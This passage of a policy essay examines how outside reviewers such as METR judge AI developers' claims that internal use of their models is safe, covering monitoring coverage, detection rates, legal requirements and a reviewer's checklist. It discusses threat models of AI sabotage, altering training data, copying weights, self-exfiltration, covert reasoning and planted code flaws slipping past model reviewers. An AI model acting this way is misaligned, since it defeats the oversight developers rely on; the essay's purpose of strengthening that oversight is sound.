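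METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is one of the few times a reviewer has explicitly used customer experience to judge a risk that lies largely inside the developer. This record is evidence against some kinds of misbehaviour, such as a strong general tendency to harm users. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would alter training data or copy weights, which almost no customer's agent could do. There is no comparable evidence for Model 2, because it has no customers.

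METR's October review covered Mythos 5 and Model 2. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

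Jurkovic and colleagues had less information than the March reviewers because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

Their reason matters more than their agreement, because a conclusion that depends on limited capability may not hold for the next model, even if nothing else changes. Limited capability makes an attempt less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce the agent's opportunities, and the agent may be just as inclined to take them. The conclusion also depends on the kind of evidence that METR had found thin in March.

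In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its capabilities either. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. It also misread some nuanced instructions and made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

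Anthropic has an internal benchmark that measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems its staff have already solved. Thezvi reports scores of 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for Model 2, which narrows the gap to the level of about 85 per cent that Anthropic thinks would correspond to a model that could fully replace its research staff. In November, after an assessment with much greater access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a result of automation. Sabotage is a different risk from fast progress, but a model that can do more of the research has more chances to tamper with it and needs less help to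 succeed.

### What outsiders want to see

In the September essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The August report is a partial exception because it sets out numbered claims, but a reviewer would not know what result would refute "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

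Delaney and colleagues propose a standard form for reports on internal use. They want a developer to write one whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover two threats, misbehaviour by the AI itself and misuse by insiders, and divide the evidence on each into means, motive and opportunity. For misbehaviour by the AI:

- Means include capability tests, the model's actual contribution to research, and its ability to reason covertly.
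- Motive includes tests that tempt the model, incidents of cheating, and logs of observed misbehaviour.
- Opportunity includes how staff use the model, what permissions it has, how the company monitors it, and tests of security and control.

An account of an agent's motive, means and opportunity would provide much of what a comparison with customer use requires. Motive corresponds roughly to conditional propensity, and means affect whether an attempt succeeds. However, "opportunity" combines the agent's access with the measures that might stop it, and a reviewer would need these separately. The list of indicators includes use cases and permissions but not how often dangerous access occurs.

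In March, METR came closer to asking for a count. It recommended a broad analysis of how people use AI inside Anthropic, what opportunities for sabotage this creates, and how the frequency of warning signs changes over time. It also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Anthropic's later changes largely address that recommendation.

Apollo Research's November 2026 report on handoff, by Pistillo and colleagues, gives measures of how much reviewing and deciding companies have left to agents. These would help test whether people still do the work that a safety case says they do. In February, Anthropic relied on a person to review each code change. By August it also had an automated reviewer based on Opus 4.8, and thezvi infers from this that people no longer do most internal code reviews. If so, most of the reviewers who might notice a flaw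 planted in the code would be models.

A model reviewing code may spot flaws that a tired engineer would miss. But if one Claude model writes the code and another reviews it, both may overlook the same flaws. METR recommended that important checks use several different models, ideally with people verifying the models' judgments. Someone judging the developer's case could also ask what share of code changes no person reads.

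Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers send regulators the details of insider threats in a confidential annex, because a public account could guide a malicious employee. They consider AI misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary. That summary could include counts of opportunities for harm, grouped into broad categories.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical text on internal use. Delaney and colleagues explain that developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers should review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company, and report on the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must follow their published framework,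 but neither law sets a minimum standard for it.

The EU's AI Act is less clear about whether it covers internal use. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more specific, but applies only to companies that sign it. Signatories must protect against self-exfiltration and sabotage by models. They must also tell the European AI Office how they use and expect to use a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

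As Delaney and colleagues describe them, none of these provisions requires a count of opportunities for harm or a detection rate. A company could comply with a careful description that leaves the size of the risk unknown. Much therefore depends on what developers promise in their own frameworks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

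### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can put these questions to any developer that argues its internal use is safe.

1. **Are the opportunity profiles separate?** The developer should describe internal use, customer use, and test and training runs separately, with rival AI developers and governments listed apart from other customers. For each, it should say which harmful actions agents could take and how often they have the chance.

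2. **What is the denominator of every rate?** The developer should name the unit, give the volume in the same unit and say whether the figure covers all the work or only the part that monitoring examined.

3. **Which internal strata have no customer data?** The developer should name them, and say what share of internal episodes they make up and what other evidence it has. If it samples those episodes and finds no attempts, it should report an upper bound rather than a rate of zero.

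4. **How much does monitoring catch?** Coverage and detection rates should be available for each setting and each main kind of harmful action. The detection rate should include every filter and human review after the first alarm. If the argument relies on repeated attempts, the developer should explain why monitoring would not miss all of them for the same reason.

5. **Which model does each piece of evidence describe?** A test of an early version may not hold for the final one, and customer records may come from an older model altogether. Before staff started using Model 2 widely, Anthropic first ran it in places with better controls. But it acknowledges that the evidence for such early reviews comes mostly or entirely from older versions of the model.

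6. **What evidence would change the rating?** Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment, which is a good start. METR had complained in March that the company never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its conclusion. A developer could commit in advance to raising its rating if planted tests showed a detection rate below a stated level, if a rival began to use its model at scale, or if a new model passed the capability limit on which the last rating depended.
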